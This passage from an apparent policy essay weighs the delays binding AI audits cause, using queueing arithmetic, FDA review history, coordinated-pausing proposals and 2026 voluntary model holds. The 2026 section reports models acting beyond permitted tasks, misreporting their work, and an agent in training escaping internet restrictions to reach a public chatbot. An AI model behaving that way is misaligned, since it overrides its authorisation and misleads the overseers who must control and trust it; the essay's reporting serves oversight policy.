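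Some customers probably would, and the risk of losing them is a reason to keep reviews short and to apply the same tests to foreign models sold in the country. It isn't a reason to release a dangerous domestic model, because a second dangerous model would add to the harm. Countries can also act on their own to some extent, as they did when they closed their airspace to the 737 MAX before the FAA grounded it. A government could stop a foreign company from selling access to a model hosted on the company's own servers. It could do very little about weights its citizens had already downloaded, so for open models it would need the developer's own government to block the release.

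## How a binding audit slows deployment

A binding audit delays a model's release even if the model passes. The developer may have to wait for the auditor to start, then has to wait for the audit to finish, and meanwhile earns nothing from a model that customers would pay for. If the model fails, repairs and further tests add to the delay. Legislators who want binding audits need a realistic estimate of the total delay, because developers will present their own.

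### Adding up the delay

Developers test their models before release anyway, so an audit causes delay only when it continues after the developer's own tests have ended. The auditor can read records, design tests and try early versions while the developer is still working on the model. The last tests have to wait for the release version, because results from an early version may not apply to it. Embedded evaluators can probably do more of their work during this period than auditors who arrive near the end.

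The auditor may also be busy with another company when the model is ready. After an adverse finding, the developer needs time to repair the model or its safeguards, and the auditor needs time to test the repair. The average delay is therefore:

expected delay = audit time not overlapped + queue + (chance of failing × time to repair and re-test)

Take an audit of eight weeks, five of which overlap with the developer's own testing, and assume that the auditor can start at once. If a model has a 25% chance of failing, and a failure adds eight weeks, the sum is:

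(8 − 5) + 0 + (0.25 × 8) = 5 weeks

Three in four models would wait three weeks and one in four would wait 11, for an average of five. If a repaired model could fail again with the same odds, the average would rise to 5.7 weeks, and one model in 16 would wait at least 19.

These inputs are invented, and eight weeks is much longer than the three METR had with GPT-5. The table shows how changing each input on its own affects the result.

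| Case | Not overlapped (weeks) | Queue (weeks) | Chance of failing | Repair and re-test (weeks) | Expected delay (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 3 | 0 | 25% | 8 | 5 |
| Auditor starts only when the developer has finished | 8 | 0 | 25% | 8 | 10 |
| Auditor busy elsewhere | 3 | 4 | 25% | 8 | 9 |
| Riskier model | 3 | 0 | 50% | 8 | 7 |
| Difficult repair | 3 | 0 | 25% | 20 | 8 |

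Of the measures in the table, giving the auditor early access saves the most time, and it doesn't require an easier test. A developer that keeps the auditor out until the last week therefore causes much of the delay it complains about.

The formula leaves out the extra time a developer may spend on safety before submitting a model if it expects a strict audit. Suppose two extra weeks of preparation reduced the chance of failing from 25% to 5%. The expected delay would be 2 + 3 + (0.05 × 8) = 5.4 weeks, slightly longer than before, but the developer would face the long wait once in 20 releases instead of once in four. Many companies would accept that trade because they have to promise launch dates to customers. Outsiders would not see the two extra weeks in any record of the audit, even though the audit caused them.

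### Five weeks in a fast race

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of model ability. Between February 2024, when GPT-4 lost the top place, and June 2026, 17 models led the index, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. If an audit delayed a leading model by five weeks and its rivals kept to their schedules, a typical seven-week lead would shrink to two weeks. An 11-week delay would usually eliminate the lead, because only three of the 17 models stayed on top for longer than that.

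The seven-week figure probably makes the race look a little faster than it is. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Counting only clear differences would make several of the leads moderately longer. Also, not all customers switch to a new model when it leads by only half a point.

If every leading developer faces the same audit and waits three weeks, their order stays the same and each lead lasts as long as before. A company loses time to a rival only when its model fails and the rival's passes, which is the incentive a binding audit is supposed to create. But if only one developer were audited, whether by requirement or by choice, it would lose three weeks of a typical seven-week lead even when its models passed.

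### What drug reviewers learned

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a new drug before a company can sell it, and Olson (2002) puts the average review between 1980 and 1992 at about two and a half years. AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies complained about the delays. In 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. In return, the agency had to meet targets for review speed.

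The average drug approval time fell by about a third, from 31.3 months in 1985–1992 to 20.8 months in 1993–1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*. Reviews now take less than a year, according to *PDUFA*, a page from BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, which wants Congress to renew the fees.

Funding and targets were introduced together, so those averages can't separate their effects. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 drug applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff. At that rate, the fall of 10.5 months would take about 320 extra staff. The amount of funding also seemed to affect speed much more than whether it came from taxpayers or industry. That is encouraging for a pooled audit fund, though faster reviews don't show that industry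 money left the reviewers' judgement unaffected.

A less welcome effect of the targets was that approvals piled up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in that rush had a noticeably different record on the market from other drugs, so time pressure may change what reviewers decide as well as how quickly they decide it. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* also points out that a target for acting on an application is different from a date when patients get the drug. A regulator could meet its target by quickly sending an application back for more work. Likewise, if an AI audit promptly reached an adverse finding, the developer would still have all the repairs to do.

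AI audits are much shorter than drug reviews, but queues behave similarly in both. Suppose one team of auditors takes eight weeks over each model, and models arrive at random times. If the team is busy for a share b of the year, a standard result in queueing theory gives:

average wait = 8 weeks × b ÷ (2 × (1 − b))

An audit team that is busy half the time keeps developers waiting four weeks on average. When the team is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 16 weeks, and at 90% it is 36. Developers that book in advance would wait less, since they know roughly when their models will be ready. Even so, a regulator that wants short delays has to pay for auditors who are sometimes idle.

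Paying auditors to wait would be cheap for the company. In the earlier example, a team of six cost $3 million a year, while the company gained $8.9 million for each day its new model was on sale. Keeping the team idle for half a year would therefore cost about as much as a four-hour delay. Finding the auditors is harder, because qualified people are scarce and paying a fee won't produce more of them in a few weeks.

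### Who held models back in 2026

Developers held back several models over safety concerns in 2026, which shows that they will sometimes accept long delays. In the best-documented case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to act beyond its permitted tasks without checking back for instructions. In some tests it also misreported what it had done, and OpenAI found it more deceptive than its predecessor.

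OpenAI's own staff tested GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI decided to pause its release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and describing its work to users. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports a trade-off between making the model persist with difficult tasks and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions. It is hard to predict how long such a repair will take, because fixing one fault can bring back another.

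The other cases followed the same pattern.

| What the developer held back | Reason | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests found unauthorised and deceptive behaviour | OpenAI |
| Training, evaluation and tool use with OpenAI's most capable models | An agent in training got past restrictions on internet access | OpenAI |
| General release of new frontier Claude models | Filters against misuse were not good enough | Anthropic |
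| Full internal use of one frontier Claude model | Testing and stronger monitoring were unfinished | Anthropic |
| Initial training of the next Claude model | Better security for the weights and better alignment | Anthropic |

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline exploited a flaw and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused most work with its strongest models until it had more safeguards. The model in the incident was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

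*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei calling the delays to commercial release and internal use "costly". The company also moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no specific incident or concern prompted that decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was dissatisfied with its progress in January.

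No outside audit appears to have held back any of these models. The UK AI Security Institute did publish a finding that a different model, GPT-6 Astra, was more likely in simulations than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks through other companies' software. OpenAI had already released the model, and the institute can't order a developer to withdraw one, so publishing the finding could only inform people and embarrass OpenAI.

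A voluntary delay is also hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company's stock market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The post accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in the filing would be legally risky, but adds that Anthropic's newest products came out on time. An auditor could easily have confirmed the dates from internal plans and computing logs.

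These decisions still count in the developers' favour. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, and Anthropic limited its own use of a model even though few outsiders would have noticed if it hadn't. But the decisions are weak evidence of what would happen if a developer and an auditor disagreed, because in every case the company itself decided how much risk was too much. It could have decided differently if a rival had been about to launch.

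### What a release audit leaves alone

An audit that can block only public release doesn't slow work inside the company. If a model fails the audit and its release is delayed by 11 weeks, the developer's engineers can use it in the meantime to design the next one. Research would continue at nearly the same speed. It might even speed up for a while, since computers reserved for customers would be free for experiments, although a long delay would also reduce the revenue that pays for those experiments.

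This gap matters more as models do more of the research. METR found that work inside Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. A release audit could pass or fail every resulting product without changing that pace.

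The principles Amodei published on 30 November would also cover the stages before release. A developer would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally. Authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risks were unacceptable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version of this wait, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

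The waiting period would slow research less than one might expect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the rule to a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Researchers lose little because they can keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on many assumptions about how AI speeds up research, but this explanation for the small effect seems sound.

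Someone also has to check that the company waits. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety and security research, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work counts. The blog post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes giving an auditor part of that job. Before using a new version of a model, a developer would file a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the weights with the auditor. It could then use that version only for safety tests during a fixed waiting period, which would start at ten days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one version for a specific purpose, such as stopping a model that was already causing damage.

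The developer could keep training the same model during the wait. annawang considered blocking further training too, but thought it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. A block would also let better training methods pile up unused, so progress might jump when it ended. The hash proves which version the company filed and when. The auditor would still need reliable logs from the company's computers to find out whether engineers used that version early.

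#### Many small updates

A developer could also avoid review by improving its models in small steps. OpenAI's main releases from August 2025 to April 2026 show how easily this could happen, even unintentionally. The scores come from Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Released | Score | Gain on the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.8 | −0.2 |
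| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 | 2.4 |

Whether an audit law covers a series of small updates can depend on which earlier model it uses for comparison. If a law required an audit whenever a model scored more than five points above the developer's previous release, none of the five updates would have needed one, although together they added 8.6 points. If the law instead compared each model with the last audited one, and GPT-5 had been audited, GPT-5.3 Codex would have needed an audit.

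Such a rule would still miss some dangers. A small gain in general ability can come with a large gain in hacking ability, and a new tool or a weaker filter can make a model more dangerous without affecting its score. The scores are also uncertain by several points, so a model measured just below the limit might actually be above it. Requiring a short review of every update, and a full audit when that review finds a significant change, would miss fewer of these dangers but take more work.

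### Stopping several developers at once

If one company's model turns out to be dangerous, its rivals may be about to build something similar. Stopping only the first company would punish it for having found the danger and do little about the others. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a scheme in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
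3. The other developers learn of the finding and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the capability, and developers put suitable safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only after developers meet agreed safety thresholds.

In one version, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, which agree that if any model fails, they will all pause, including those the auditor isn't examining at the time. This removes one of the strongest motives for hiding a problem, because rivals won't overtake the company that reports it.

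Stopping every developer when one fails also multiplies the delay. Suppose five developers each have an independent 25% chance of failing an audit. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76%. If any failure stopped all five for eight weeks, the expected delay in the earlier example would rise from five weeks to about nine. The true delay would probably be lower, because developers use similar methods and their failures would coincide more often than this calculation assumes. A sensible agreement would still pause only models with a similar ability, and let a developer resume once it had shown that its own model was safe.

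Under coordinated pausing, a developer with a weak model would lose little if everyone stopped, and it could gain time to catch up. It might therefore argue for a very broad pause after any failure, including its own. The auditor should decide which models are similar enough to the failed one to pause, without giving the developers a vote.

American competition law is another obstacle to a joint pause by AI developers. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that the pause would automatically be illegal if a court regarded it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. The risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to pausing. A law requiring each developer to pause would probably be safer, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

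In June 2026, Anthropic asked frontier developers to build a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or stop AI development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. It was concerned that AI might start to improve itself faster than society could manage. Anthropic's pledge that month depended on other developers joining in, which is reasonable for a company in a close race, but Tech Trenches calls it a pledge "that never has to be kept" because some rival will always refuse. A shared auditor with legal authority would remove that excuse, at least within one country.

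### Does delay help rivals?

Some critics of Amodei's proposals worry that tighter rules would restrict competition and strengthen established companies, while others worry about China. According to WPXI, Amodei himself calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers is seldom more than six to 12 months.

An audit delay looks tolerable compared with the American lead over China. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A five-week delay equals about a sixth of the average gap, while an eleven-week delay equals more than a third of it and nearly two-thirds of the smallest gap.

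The delays also matter more if they accumulate. If every American release slipped by five weeks while training continued on schedule, customers would always get models five weeks late, but the delay would not grow. If a company couldn't start training a model until the previous one had passed its audit, each generation would add another five weeks. At three generations a year, the company would lose 15 weeks annually, and a seven-month lead over Chinese developers would disappear in about two years unless they slowed down too. So the rules that would do most to close the internal-deployment gap could also do most to help foreign rivals.

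Open-weight models also limit how long a delay remains useful. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. If an auditor held back a closed model for six months because it could break into networks, someone might publish an open model with similar skills before the delay ended. The delay would still give hospitals and banks time to strengthen their defences, but a long block on closed models makes little sense if nobody audits the open ones.

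Anthropic's experience suggests that a long delay need not ruin a developer. The company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Even so, its annualized revenue reportedly exceeded $65 billion by the end of July. Nobody can know how much more it would have earned by releasing the model earlier, and a smaller company might not have survived four months without its best product.

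### Does an audit speed up adoption?

Supporters of audits reply that customers will adopt a model sooner if they trust it. This could be true for some customers even when the audit delays the launch. Suppose a hospital normally spends 12 weeks checking a new model, but would need only 5 if a respected auditor had already tested it. If the audit delayed the launch by 5 weeks, the hospital could start using the model after 10 weeks instead of 12. But a programmer who would have signed up on the first day would get the model 5 weeks later.

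The argument therefore works best for cautious buyers such as hospitals, banks and governments, and only if the audit covers what they care about. An audit of biological weapons risk would save no time for a hospital worried about patients' records. Nobody seems to have measured whether frontier audits shorten these buyers' reviews.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice once candidates told them this. He thinks customers sometimes have the same effect. Such reputational pressure might encourage developers to accept audits voluntarily, but he gives no figures, and a company can earn a good reputation from an audit that could never have stopped a deployment.

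Anthropic's share price gives little evidence of whether investors feared the cost of the training delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day the company announced it, but funds that track a global share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the announcement.

### Is delay itself the benefit?

Some people want AI development to slow down regardless of what an audit finds. They think any delay gives researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI and everyone else more time to prepare.

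How much time each writer thinks is needed depends on how hard they think the problem is. Amodei believes that careful work could make the risks very small, and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises this position as competent engineering plus moderate caution, and thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that very low risk would require many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

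On that view, the time gained from a five-week audit is almost irrelevant. Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and the waiting periods Gould and Bostock estimate are much shorter than that. For anyone who mainly wants to slow the race, release audits are not enough, and international agreements and limits on training are better options.

For less extreme dangers, delay is worth little unless somebody uses the time to find or fix a problem. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* explains that a longer drug review deprives society of benefits when the drug is good and prevents harm when it is harmful. Suppose that 5% of new AI models are dangerous and would each do $1 billion of harm a week, while each safe model would bring benefits of $100 million a week. Holding every model back for a week would, by itself, avoid an expected $50 million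 of harm per model but give up an expected $95 million of benefits.

An audit that catches most of the dangerous models can prevent more harm than its delay costs. A five-week delay costs $475 million in lost benefits for an average model. If the auditor detects 80% of the dangerous models, and each would otherwise have stayed on sale for the rest of the year, the expected harm avoided is about $1.9 billion. Blocking some safe models by mistake would reduce this advantage. A weak audit that took just as long would cost the same and catch much less, so legislators gain little by shortening an audit until it can no longer find anything.

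The delay can also improve the next model if developers can shorten it through their own work. Amodei wrote in his November essay that he was open to limiting the computing power used for AI research, but preferred to block training or deployment when a model's safeguards did not match its abilities. Johnson reports that Amodei preferred such blocks because they give companies an incentive to build safer technology. A limit on computing power would slow all developers equally, whereas a careful developer could get through an audit in three weeks while a careless one waited 11 weeks.
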